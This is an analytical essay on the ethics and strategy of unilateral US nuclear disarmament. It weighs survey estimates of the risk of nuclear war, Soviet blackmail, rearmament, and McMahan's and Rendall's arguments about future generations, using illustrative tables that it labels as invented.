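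The largest survey is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024), by Williams, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. They asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. Participants had to explain their forecasts, and typically spent about nine hours on this questionnaire and a second one about policies.

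| Survey | Respondents | Event | Estimate | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Lugar, 2005 | 79 specialists | Nuclear attack anywhere within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| PS21, 2015 | 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 6.8% | 0.28% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 12 experts | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
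| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 experts | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The high figure in the Lugar survey is for *any* nuclear attack, including one by terrorists, so it is little use for estimating w1. Scouras also criticises the survey because it included no attempt to control bias or record the experts' reasoning. The experts' answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Ten years passed without a nuclear attack, but that was the likely outcome even if the chance of one was 20 per cent.

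The experts in the 2024 survey also disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent, compared with 0.15 to 2.3 per cent for superforecasters. The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their lower figure seriously. But most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolved within one to six months, and nobody has shown that the skill extends to twenty-year forecasts.

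Their answers also suggest that McMahan was right, in his third reason, to worry mainly about false alarms. Williams and colleagues separated an accidental detonation, in which a weapon explodes without orders because safeguards fail, from an inadvertent one, in which leaders fire because they wrongly think they are under attack. The typical expert would triple his forecast of catastrophe after an inadvertent detonation before 2030 and leave it unchanged after an accidental one. Some respondents would lower it after an accidental one, because they thought the shock might make governments more careful.

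These figures cannot serve directly as w1 because they include wars in which the United States might take no part, such as one between India and Pakistan, and American disarmament would not remove that danger. Experts typically put the chance that a conflict between Russia and NATO would be the main cause of a catastrophe, if one happened, at 20 to 25 per cent. A quarter of their 5 per cent estimate gives a little over a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused mainly by such a conflict by 2045. But these experts were asked in 2024, and they were not estimating the danger of the confrontation in the early 1980s, when the superpowers had several times as many weapons as the United States and Russia have now.

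The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests that more careful questions may not bring the answers much closer together. Researchers held three workshops with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts, who considered hypothetical crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis had already killed 25 people. The participants estimated the chance of each further step, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of such an attack differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

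Multiplying the probabilities of the steps magnifies small disagreements about each one. With five steps, a 10 per cent chance at each gives 1 in 100,000, while a 1 per cent chance at each gives 1 in 10 billion. The specialists did not differ systematically from the forecasters. The estimates are chances of escalation once a particular crisis has begun, so estimating w1 also requires estimating how often such crises occur.

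In about two-thirds of cases, the participants' estimates implied that a nuclear war was more likely to stop at an early stage than to escalate to the next. If they are right, a good estimate of how often somebody will use a nuclear weapon could be several times too high for full-scale war. McMahan, by contrast, thought a two-sided nuclear war was unlikely to stay limited.

Even without the extreme answers, the estimates vary enough to change what Lackey's factor of fifteen implies. If the yearly rates from the 2024 survey held for thirty years, the experts' median would give a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe and the superforecasters' median 1.4 per cent. If w1 were 7 per cent, disarming would lead to fewer expected deaths even if a one-sided attack were certain. If w1 were 1.4 per cent, disarming would do so only if the chance of such an attack were below about 21 per cent.

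## What a disarmed superpower would face: attack, blackmail, domination and rearmament

Suppose that w1, the chance of full-scale war while both sides stay armed, is a few per cent over thirty years. Whether the United States should accept that risk depends on d2, the chance that the Soviet Union would come to dominate a disarmed America, and w2, the chance that full-scale nuclear war would happen even after America disarmed. No superpower has ever disarmed alone, so people who argued about d2 and w2 had to reason mostly from what the Soviet Union might want and what might stop it.

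### The exchange of 1983

Hardin (1986), in *Deterrence and Moral Theory*, held that nuclear weapons make outcomes matter more than actions, because they may cause the worst outcome imaginable. His 1983 disagreement with Lackey was therefore much more about what the outcomes would be than about whether outcomes should decide the question.

"Unilateral versus Mutual Disarmament" is a reply to Lackey, who had compared three strategies that the United States could carry out alone. Mutual disarmament is not one of them, because it requires Soviet consent. Even if mutual disarmament would be best, that does not make deterrence better than disarming alone. The possibility of mutual disarmament affects Lackey's comparison only if disarming alone would make an agreement less likely, for instance because the Americans would have no weapons left to trade for Soviet ones. Keeping the weapons would then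 have a benefit that his count of deaths leaves out.

Kavka had already taken a position on d2 before he wrote his reply, "Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament". By McMahan's account, when Kavka proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle in 1980, he assumed that Soviet domination of a disarmed America was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence.

Lackey could accept something close to that assumption and still recommend disarming, because his factor of fifteen allows a one-sided attack to be much more likely than full-scale war. This only partly answers Kavka, because he was worried about domination, which a count of deaths can miss.

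Lackey answered both critics in "Disarmament Revisited". Two years later he cited their criticisms but repeated the factor of fifteen and drew the same conclusion from it.

### Why attack a country that has no nuclear weapons?

McMahan argued in 1986 that disarming would make nuclear war much less likely, mostly because it would remove the dangers he saw in deterrence. A disarmed America could not launch a first strike, and the Soviet Union would have no American missiles to destroy in one. Research into new weapons would slow once one of the two main competitors dropped out. No American missile could go off by accident, and an accidental Soviet launch could not start a chain of retaliation. He also expected the Soviets to be less afraid and thought they might scrap many missiles that existed only to hit American silos and bomber bases.

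The argument about accidents is only partly right, because a Soviet missile launched by accident could still destroy an American city. Those deaths should be counted with the deaths from one-sided attacks. False alarms would be less dangerous, since a Soviet officer who saw what looked like an American missile launch would have little reason to believe it if America had no missiles.

Soviet cuts would also give a disarmed country only limited protection, because a blackmailer needs few weapons. A Soviet-era essay that the National Institute for Public Policy (2023) published from its archives argues that any power with a handful of hidden nuclear weapons could blackmail a disarmed country.

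The obvious objection to all these reasons is that they ignore deterrence. If fear of retaliation prevents a Soviet attack, removing that fear could cause one. McMahan replied by asking what motive the Soviet Union would have. He ruled out self-defence, since a disarmed America would pose no offensive threat, and thought it excessively cynical to suppose sheer malice. The most plausible motive left was coercion, in which the Soviets would use or threaten a few nuclear strikes to force a surrender. He concluded that people who feared nuclear war after disarmament were really afraid of nuclear blackmail. Rendall also thinks an enemy is most unlikely to launch a full-scale nuclear strike on a non-nuclear state, though it might use a few weapons to coerce one.

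McMahan considered one other motive for a Soviet attack, which was to stop the United States from ever rearming. He replied that the Soviet Union would have to destroy every nuclear reactor in the United States, and that the prospect of so much fallout around the globe would surely deter it.

A country that wants plutonium for bombs needs a plant to separate it from spent reactor fuel, and the United States had only a few of those. It would also have had tonnes of plutonium from its old warheads, unless disarmament included disposing of it. An attacker could therefore hope to delay rearmament by hitting a few sites and leaving the power stations alone.

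American disarmament might also make a Soviet attack on China more likely, if fear of the United States was holding the Soviet Union back. McMahan doubted that this fear was the restraint. He thought the United States extremely unlikely to retaliate on China's behalf even if it kept its weapons, and he expected Soviet leaders to worry more about their country's reputation.

### What would hold a blackmailer back

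McMahan thought one could argue that Soviet military policy was mainly defensive, in which case disarming would hardly raise the chance of blackmail. But he did not want to rely on this, so he granted that disarming might raise the chance significantly and described three restraints that would remain even without the fear of nuclear retaliation.

One restraint on Soviet blackmail was the risk of American rearmament. Nuclear threats would almost certainly provoke the United States into trying to rebuild its arsenal, so the Soviet Union would risk facing a nuclear-armed rival again. But a blackmailer could anticipate this, and would presumably begin by demanding that America stop all work on nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. Rebuilding a usable arsenal might take months, while an ultimatum can expire in a day, so the prospect of rearmament protects better against slow pressure than against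 a sudden threat.

McMahan also expected other countries to arm. The Soviet Union could not subdue the whole world at once, and frightened countries with the necessary technology might build nuclear weapons to use against it. Britain, France and China already had them. Lackey saw the British and French arsenals as a sign that neither country based its security on American deterrence. If so, American disarmament would leave those two countries less exposed than one might expect. But their example suggests that countries that doubt American protection arm themselves, and West Germany and Japan might have done so before anyone was blackmailed. McMahan counted proliferation among the causes of nuclear war, so he cannot treat it here as only a benefit.

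The last restraint was the difficulty of ruling the United States. Even after a surrender, the Soviet Union would have to control a large country whose people were unusually united against Soviet communism. McMahan thought these problems would be insurmountable.

A blackmailer could dominate a disarmed country without occupying it. After the Second World War, Finland kept its elections and market economy but deferred to Moscow in foreign policy. A Soviet government might have been content with an America that left NATO and stayed out of its way. Full occupation could therefore be very unlikely even if milder forms of domination were not. The harm D must be the harm of the same kind of domination whose probability is d2. If d2 is high because it includes every forced concession, it cannot be multiplied by the harm of a Soviet occupation.

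McMahan admitted that the size of the increase in d was "a matter of speculation". He still found it hard to believe that disarming would raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war. As he recognised, this depends on how much disarming would reduce the risk of war. If the chance of war falls from 7 per cent (w1) to 1 per cent (w2), his claim holds as long as the chance of domination rises by no more than about 6 percentage points. If the chance of war falls from 1.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent, the limit is about 1 point. The three restraints do not look reliable enough to guarantee so small an increase. McMahan would then have to argue that war is so much worse than domination that a larger increase is acceptable.

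Some of the strongest supporters of deterrence unintentionally helped his case. They had warned that apparently insignificant weaknesses in the American position could give the Soviets a psychological advantage and let them coerce even an armed America into surrender. If they were right, d1 was well above zero, and America faced some danger of domination whether or not it disarmed.

### Conventional war after disarmament

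The possibility of any war turning nuclear helped protect Western Europe as well as the United States. Without American nuclear weapons, a Soviet government might have thought invading West Germany worth the risk. McMahan considered this the strongest challenge to his claim that the other disadvantages of disarming would not outweigh the benefit.

McMahan's main answer was that a state can deter an invasion with a defence strong enough to make it fail, rather than by threatening to punish the attacker. He thought a threat to defend oneself was generally more believable than a threat to retaliate against a nuclear power, because defending oneself is less dangerous. He also thought NATO could afford such a defence. Its European members alone had a substantially larger combined gross domestic product than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance.

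NATO's members could afford larger armies, but the alliance had relied on nuclear weapons partly to avoid paying for enough soldiers and tanks. If the United States disarmed before its allies had built up their forces, the danger would be greatest in the first years.

Soviet commanders could also have used tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range and meant for the battlefield, to break through the new defences. McMahan denied that such weapons give a decisive advantage. This is hard to accept when only one side has them, because a defender who masses troops to stop a tank attack also gives the attacker a target for a nuclear strike.

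McMahan also argued that if modern conventional war would be almost as terrible as nuclear war, as his opponents said, the prospect of it should deter an attacker almost as well. But the nuclear optimists had a reason to disagree. Leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win them, and European governments went to war in 1939 even though they knew what the previous war had been like.

### Rearmament in the calculation

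McMahan relied on the prospect of American rearmament to discourage both blackmail and invasion. But this prospect deters only if America would probably rearm, and rearming would bring back the risk of full-scale war. Anything that makes rearmament more likely may therefore both lower d2 and raise w2.

Rendall objected that disarmament could make nuclear war more likely, because states that have had nuclear weapons cannot reliably bind themselves not to rebuild them during a conflict. He expected that in a rearmament race their command and control would be haphazard, and that a state believing it was ahead might start a preventive war.

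Rendall's clearest example is Pakistan. He thinks it ought to give up its nuclear weapons for the sake of future generations and, in a war with India, accept defeat instead of rebuilding them, but he is sure it would not accept defeat. A government that knows it would abandon the best policy during a war, when doing so is most dangerous, should not plan on that policy. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, Rendall says that here "it is best to intend the second best", which means keeping a very small arsenal.

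Lackey's comparison of deaths set w2 at zero. Adding it back gives a stricter test. With a as the chance of a one-sided attack and full-scale war fifteen times as deadly, disarming has fewer expected deaths if:

w1 − w2 > a / 15

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of full-scale war is 2 per cent under deterrence and 1.5 per cent after disarming. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, and fifteen times that gives a break-even chance of a one-sided attack of 7.5 per cent. So disarming is better if the chance of a one-sided attack is 5 per cent and worse if it is 10 per cent. The break-even chance was 30 per cent when w2, the chance of full-scale war after disarming, was zero.

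If full-scale war would kill 150 million people and a one-sided attack 10 million, keeping the weapons results in 3 million expected deaths. Disarming results in 2.25 million from full-scale war alone. A 5 per cent chance of a one-sided attack raises the total for disarming to 2.75 million, which is still lower than for keeping the weapons, but a 10 per cent chance raises it to 3.25 million, which is higher.

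If rearmament is the only way a full-scale war could start, w2 is the chance that America rearms multiplied by the chance that rearming leads to such a war. The next table keeps w1 at 2 per cent and shows how low the chance of a one-sided attack must be for disarming to result in fewer expected deaths. The figures are again invented.

| Chance that America rearms | 5% chance that rearming leads to war | 10% chance | 20% chance |
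|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 22.5% | 15% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 15% | disarming never better |
| 20% | 15% | disarming never better | disarming never better |

The disarmer does not need rearmament to be impossible, but the product of the two chances has to stay well below 2 per cent.

The same arithmetic shows when the prospect of rearmament is worth having as a restraint on blackmail. One percentage point of w2, the chance of full-scale war, adds as many expected deaths as fifteen points of a, the chance of a one-sided attack. Suppose the prospect of rearmament cuts a from 25 to 10 per cent. If it also raises w2 by more than 1 point, a promise never to rearm would reduce expected deaths, provided America could somehow make and keep it.

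However, a war during rearmament might be much smaller than the one people feared in the 1980s. Rendall thinks states would probably fight before both sides had secure arsenals, while they still had few weapons. After unilateral disarmament, only the American arsenal would be small, because the Soviet Union would still have its own. But the Soviet Union might stop once it had destroyed the new American weapons. If such a war killed 40 million people, a 1.5 per cent chance of it would add only 0.6 million expected deaths, and disarming would be better as long as the chance of a one-sided attack was below 24 per cent. Rendall worries about the aftermath, when the survivors would most likely build large arsenals and nobody would want to try disarming again.

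A preventive strike is the most dangerous possibility, and there is some precedent for considering one. Lackey notes that the United States contemplated preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954 and against China in 1964. The Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb in 1948. Eisenhower considered a pre-emptive attack shortly before the Soviets could strike America with nuclear weapons but, according to Hardin, had rejected the idea by the autumn of 1954.

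It is encouraging that an armed superpower let its rivals catch up, but Lackey also says that in all three cases the main reasons for holding back were military, not moral. This counts against his own policy, because a Soviet Union with thousands of missiles would have had much weaker military reasons to hold back while a disarmed America assembled its first few new warheads.

Rendall concedes that his objection fails if a state cannot rearm quickly. After decades without building bombs, the people who knew how to build them would be gone, and relearning the skill might take years. The danger from a rearmament race would shrink, but so would the protection that McMahan expected from the prospect of rearmament.

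### The record of nuclear coercion

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, but this monopoly was not enough to let it dictate to the Soviet Union. In those years Communist governments took control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 the Soviets cut the land routes to West Berlin. They lifted the blockade the following May, after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

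But the Americans did not really try to exploit their monopoly. Hardin mentions Russell's proposal that they give the Soviet Union an ultimatum not to develop nuclear weapons, but they never gave one. They also had only about fifty bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by marching into Western Europe. The Soviet Union of the 1980s had far more weapons, and missiles to deliver them. The American monopoly also lasted only four years. By the 5 per cent test used earlier for nuclear war, four years without domination rule out only a yearly chance of domination above about 53 per cent.

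Japan surrendered after two nuclear attacks, but it was already losing the war, so its surrender is weak evidence of what a nuclear threat alone would achieve against an undefeated country.

Political scientists who have studied many smaller cases distinguish deterrence from compellence, which includes blackmail and aims to make a rival do something or stop what it is already doing. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001 and found that states with nuclear weapons were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. They argue that a state would usually lose more than it gained by carrying out a nuclear threat, so the target has good reason not to believe the threat.

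Matthew Kroenig, by contrast, argues in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) that the state with the stronger arsenal can run greater risks in a crisis and is therefore more likely to get its way. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) re-examined the documents on four crises that supporters of this view cite: Cuba in 1962, the Soviet-Chinese border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan. They conclude that the leaders making the decisions found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. They also note that the side with the larger arsenal sometimes made concessions.

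This is a good reason to doubt that a state with 5,000 warheads can coerce a state with 500. It is little evidence about a state with none, because in all four crises the main nuclear power faced another nuclear-armed state. Preble and Ruiz hold that a state needs a secure second-strike capability and that anything beyond this adds no security. A disarmed America would lack that capability, so someone could accept their whole case against Kroenig and still oppose unilateral disarmament.

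Sechser and Fuhrmann's result bears more directly on d2, because many of the threats they studied had non-nuclear targets. It fits well-known cases of non-nuclear states defying nuclear ones, such as North Vietnam's long war against the United States and Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. But the nuclear powers had limited stakes in these cases. Dominating the other superpower would have been a much larger prize, and a government might run larger risks for it. Many non-nuclear states also have a nuclear-armed ally, whereas a disarmed America would have had only Britain and France. The findings are a reason to lower an estimate of d2 that assumes blackmail would succeed, but they don't justify treating d2 as negligible.

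Ukraine gave up nuclear weapons and was later attacked by a nuclear-armed neighbour. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 of its strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

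The political scientist John Mearsheimer urged Ukraine to keep the weapons. Rendall, writing before either attack, granted that keeping them might have discouraged Russia from attacking. But he added that if Mearsheimer was right that war would always recur, keeping the weapons would surely have meant losing Kiev eventually.

Ukraine is still an imperfect test of what would have happened to a disarmed America. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine gave up warheads it could not readily have used. Trying to take control of them might have provoked a confrontation in the 1990s. Ukraine also had a much weaker economy and army than Russia and no ally obliged to defend it. Russia invaded with conventional forces and used nuclear threats mainly to discourage other countries from intervening. Ukraine did not surrender to those threats. Its experience therefore supports the worry about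 conventional war more than the one about blackmail.

The timing does matter for estimates of d2. Russia seized Crimea eighteen years after the last warheads left Ukraine. Someone who assumed the danger would pass within a few years of disarmament would have declared Ukraine safe long before then.

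## Nuclear war against Soviet domination: how much worse, and for whom

Disarming could be the better policy even if it raised the chance of Soviet domination by more than it lowered the chance of war. Whether it would be depends on W/D, which is how many times worse full-scale war would be than domination. McMahan argued in his 1986 essay that war would be far worse, mainly because of its effect on people not yet born.

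### The structure of McMahan's argument

His argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination (a) where future generations are concerned, (b) for people in the United States and allied countries, and (c) for people in neutral countries and in the Soviet bloc.
2. Preventing nuclear war therefore matters considerably more than preventing domination.
3. Deterrence as then practised would very probably prevent domination, but had a significant chance of leading to nuclear war, even within about thirty years.
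4. Replacing it with non-nuclear defence would make war less likely and domination more likely. It would not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war.
5. The other drawbacks of disarming, added to the greater risk of domination, would not outweigh the lower risk of war.
6. One policy is better than another if it lowers the chance of a very bad outcome, even if it raises the chance of a significantly less bad one. This holds only if the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and the policy's other bad effects do not tip the balance.
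7. Unilateral nuclear disarmament with non-nuclear defence is therefore better than the existing policy of deterrence.

Premise 6 sets a stricter test for disarming than a comparison of expected harm does. Suppose disarming lowers the chance of war by 6 percentage points. A 7-point rise in the chance of domination would presumably satisfy the premise, and a 25-point rise would not. But if war is five times as bad as domination, disarming has the lower expected harm for any rise below 30 points. McMahan noted that the more important it is to prevent war, the larger the rise in the risk of domination we should accept. So if disarming turned out to raise that risk by much more than he expected, he could still defend it by arguing that war is much worse than domination.

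McMahan also allowed an exception, which the philosopher Robert McKim had suggested to him. He accepted that it might be rational to keep the weapons if disarming would make domination close to certain. In an invented example, deterrence carries a 60 per cent chance of war and a 20 per cent chance of domination, while disarming removes the risk of war but makes domination certain. Disarming then lowers the chance of war by 60 points and raises the chance of domination by 80. Someone might not consider that rise "significantly greater" than the fall, in which case premise 6 favours disarming. But disarming would also give up the 20 per cent chance of escaping both disasters.

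His conclusion applies only to disarmament compared with the deterrence policy of the time. He thought minimal deterrence, which means keeping only the smallest arsenal that would reliably deter a nuclear attack, might be better than that policy in some ways without being worse in any. The Soviet response to deep American cuts would also help predict the response to complete disarmament.

### Americans, Soviets and everyone else

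McMahan thought a two-sided nuclear war would probably kill most people in the United States and allied countries. Most people who lived under Soviet domination found their lives worth living, and he expected that most people in the West would too. War would therefore be worse than domination for most of those killed.

Some people said they would rather die than live under Soviet rule. One reply was that domination would leave them free to choose death, while war would kill people who wanted to live. Someone who cares about liberty should therefore prefer domination to war.

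This reply gives a rough upper limit on how bad domination could be for one person. If a person can escape it by dying, it can't be much worse for him than death. But the reply doesn't establish how much better than death domination would be, which we need to know to estimate W/D. It also hardly applies to people who care mainly about the freedom of their children or their country, since their own deaths would protect neither.

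War would not preserve liberty for the survivors either. The historian Michael Howard argued that any government that emerged in America after a nuclear war would have to be authoritarian. Some people might still prefer life after a nuclear war to life under the Soviets, but McMahan pointed out that they could not count on surviving the war.

He was less certain that war would be worse for neutral countries. It might kill most of their people, or it might cause a limited number of deaths from fallout, more cancer and birth defects, and economic collapse. Even in the milder case, he expected the upheaval to produce governments as repressive as those in the Soviet bloc. But Soviet domination might leave many of these people no worse off than they already were. He asked whether one would rather be a dissident in Poland in the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah, whom the United States had supported.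 He thought war was indisputably worse for the Soviets themselves, because it would kill them.

The figures below illustrate how much the comparison depends on whom we count. The populations are approximate, and everything else is invented. We assume that Soviet domination is a fifth as bad as death for each person in the West and a twentieth as bad for each person in neutral countries.

| Group | People | Killed by war | Harm of domination, in deaths |
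|---|---|---|---|
| United States and its allies | 700 million | 400 million | 140 million |
| Soviet Union and its allies | 400 million | 200 million | none |
| Everyone else | 3.8 billion | 400 million | 190 million |

If only the West counts, war is about 2.9 times as bad as domination. Including the Soviet bloc raises the figure to 4.3. Then adding everyone else lowers it to 3.0, because a small loss of freedom adds up when 3.8 billion people suffer it. But if McMahan was right that domination would leave people in neutral countries no worse off, the figure is 7.1. The figure therefore depends heavily on his comparison of Poland with Iran, and he admitted that a world under Soviet domination was hard to predict.

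### People not yet born

A person willing to die for his country might think that everyone should be willing to risk nuclear war for it. McMahan replied that each individual may accept the risk only because he assumes that others will live on. A nuclear war might kill everyone, and McMahan thought it was of the utmost moral importance that future generations exist.

An obvious objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. If war wiped out humanity, no future people would exist to be harmed, whereas domination would leave future people living without freedom. On this view, concern for future people's interests is a reason to prevent domination but not to prevent extinction.

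McMahan answered with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, now known as the non-identity problem. If the Soviet Union came to dominate the world, people's lives would change everywhere. Different couples would meet, and even couples who would have met anyway would conceive at different times, from different sperm and eggs, and so have different children. Eventually nobody alive would have existed without Soviet domination. As long as their lives were worth living, these people could not complain that domination had made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

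So for most future people, the reason to prevent domination has to be impersonal, such as that the world is better if the people in it are free, rather than that domination would harm them. McMahan thought that, impersonally, it must matter more that future people exist and have lives worth living than that they are free of Soviet rule. He added that Soviet domination could not be expected to last for ever.

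He then gave three reasons for thinking it important that future generations exist. People alive now would find many of their projects pointless if they expected to be the last generation. That is a harm to existing people, though, so it belongs with the harms already counted. It may also be valuable in itself for human culture to continue. His longest argument is about whether creating a person can benefit that person:

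- It is wrong, other things being equal, to create someone whose life would be so miserable that it was worse than no life at all.
- The best explanation is that creating such a person harms him.
- If creating a person with a miserable life harms him, creating a person with a good life benefits him.
- We have a moral reason to benefit people.
- We therefore have a moral reason to create people who would have good lives.

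One could resist the conclusion by claiming that an act is wrong only if it is bad or worse for someone who exists at some time. McMahan called this the Complainant Requirement. Under it, a miserable child would have a complaint, but a happy child who is never born would not. He rejected the requirement with another of Parfit's examples, in which a policy brings small benefits now but permanently lowers the quality of life in the distant future. Because the policy also changes who is born, it makes nobody worse off, yet it seems clearly wrong.

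The argument from benefits can't explain why extinction seems so much worse than other ways of having fewer people. Suppose we could settle a second planet and double the number of future people. Deciding not to would deny life to about as many people as extinction would, but few of us would think it was as bad. McMahan explained the difference with his other two reasons, because leaving the second planet empty would neither end human culture nor make existing people's lives pointless.

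If adding good lives always makes the world better, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than any smaller population with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. To avoid it, McMahan proposed treating the quality of life and the number of lives as separate values. Quality matters more, and the lower it is, the more extra lives are needed to offset a further fall. Below a certain level, no number of extra lives is enough.

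This answer makes his comparison with domination harder, because domination mainly lowers the quality of lives while extinction prevents lives from existing. Because he says that quality matters more, he needs the loss of quality under domination to be fairly small or temporary. He also defended his argument by pointing out that the reason to create happy people need not be strong, but a weak reason would not make the existence of future generations a matter of the utmost importance. He would have to base much of that importance on the value of human culture.

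### What a larger W/D does to the comparison

The next table uses two estimates of how much disarming might reduce the chance of war. Each entry is the most the chance of domination could rise, in percentage points, before disarming would cause more expected harm than keeping the weapons.

| War compared with domination | Chance of war falls from 7% to 1% | Chance of war falls from 1.4% to 0.4% |
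|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 6 | 1 |
| 3 times as bad | 18 | 3 |
| 10 times as bad | 60 | 10 |
| 100 times as bad | any rise | any rise |

If nuclear war is only three times as bad as Soviet domination, someone who argues for disarmament and accepts the lower estimate of the risk of war has to show that disarming would hardly increase the danger of domination. If war is a hundred times as bad, that danger no longer matters, and neither does most of the dispute about what could restrain a blackmailer.

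But if a rearmament race raised the chance of war from 1.4 to 1.5 per cent, a high W/D would count against disarming. If war were a hundred times as bad as domination, disarming would have to lower the chance of domination by 10 percentage points to offset the added risk of war, and nobody expected it to lower that chance at all.

### If war spares humanity, or domination never ends

When McMahan wrote the essay in the spring of 1983, most scientists seemed to think nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction. He argued that a large war would still greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives. In a later note, he added that work on nuclear winter had made extinction seem much more likely. In 2007, Rendall cited research from the 1990s indicating that even a catastrophic war would probably not kill everyone.

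Even a tiny chance of extinction can outweigh the immediate deaths if future people count as much as people alive today. Carl Sagan and Richard Turco, two of the scientists who developed the theory of nuclear winter, estimated that about a quadrillion people would live if humanity lasted another 10 million years. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of a billion lives, as many as the war kills in the earlier table. If each person who is never born counts a thousandth as much as a person killed, the chance has to be one in a thousand to matter as much as those deaths.

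But domination could also affect the distant future. McMahan claimed that it would not last for ever, but he gave no argument for this, saying only that nobody could expect it to. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 does not prove him right, because the country had by then faced an armed rival for forty years. The political scientist Kenneth Oye, whom Rendall cites, held that the long standoff between the superpowers helped to liberalise the Soviet Union. Without serious rivals, it might have lasted much longer.

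Suppose permanent domination would make every future life a fifth less valuable. Extinction would then be five times as bad as permanent domination, because it would destroy all of the future's value instead of a fifth. But war might not lead to extinction, and domination might not be permanent. The table takes both possibilities into account and shows how many times worse war would be than domination. It counts only these permanent losses, and the figures are invented.

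| Chance that war causes extinction | 0.1% chance that domination is permanent | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 500 | 50 | 5 |

Domination comes out worse if it is more than five times as likely to be permanent as war is to cause extinction. A war that left humanity alive but permanently poorer would raise all these figures. Still, counting future generations does not automatically favour disarming. It makes the result depend on two probabilities even harder to estimate than the chance of war.

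### Is there any reason to create happy people?

Other philosophers deny that preventing future lives counts as a harm. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, accepts that coming into existence can benefit a person and that people who might never exist matter morally, but she argues that not all their losses matter. On her view, a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the outcome in which he is born, but a happy child's loss of a good life does not count against the outcome in which he is never born.

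This blocks McMahan's step from avoiding harm to creating benefits. It is also less vulnerable than the Complainant Requirement to Parfit's example of the harmful policy, because for Roberts a person can be worse off than in some available alternative even if that alternative isn't one of those being compared. But that helps only if some available policy would have produced the same people with better lives.

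Roberts also discusses a later example of McMahan's, in which settling a distant planet would create many happy people and a much smaller number of miserable ones. If only the misery counts, it seems we must leave the planet empty. The same reasoning would favour extinction, since any long future will include some miserable lives. Roberts replies that settling the planet is permissible because each possible person would have a good chance of a happy life, but she accepts that the outcome with the settlers is worse than the one without them. This concession is a problem for anyone estimating W, because W measures how bad an outcome is, whether or not it is permissible to bring it about.

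In a 2024 paper that she quotes, McMahan admits that his view faces a dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If the reason to create happy people is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of us would accept.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, also does not count the loss of future lives as a reason why extinction is wrong. She takes a contractualist view, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Extinction can be wrong on this view because existing people suffer, die or endure psychological trauma, but not because it prevents births or ends civilisation.

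If she or Roberts is right, McMahan loses most of the support his first premise gets from future generations, but he can still count the harm to people already alive. In the earlier illustration, that harm made war three to seven times as bad as domination. Disarming could still be the better policy, but he would need to be much more confident that it would not greatly increase the danger of domination.

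### Rendall on who pays for deterrence

Rendall relies less on extinction. In 2007 he argued that even if nuclear weapons make war very unlikely, they protect people alive now at the expense of later generations. Deterrence improves each generation's chance of peace until it fails. The generation that suffers the war has had some of that benefit, but its descendants have to live with the damage. Rendall (2021) argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* that future generations would be the largest group of victims of a major nuclear war.

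Rendall supports this with three theories of justice. One comes from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their position in society. Rendall supposes they also do not know whether they will be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700, and thinks they would refuse to rely on thousands of nuclear weapons. He also argues that later generations deserve opportunities as good as ours, and that centuries of suffering after a war would outweigh the benefits of the peace before it.

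The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that people who have enjoyed liberty should not assume that their descendants would want only life. He argued that we all accept some risk of death for other goods when we get into a car. Rendall replied that a car accident does not threaten the conditions for life on earth, and that life can last far longer than any political system. He asked whether the Crusaders would have had the right to risk a nuclear holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. For the same reason, he thought that states without nuclear weapons should not build them, even if this left them more vulnerable to blackmail or conquest. He allowed a possible exception for a state whose enemies intended genocide.

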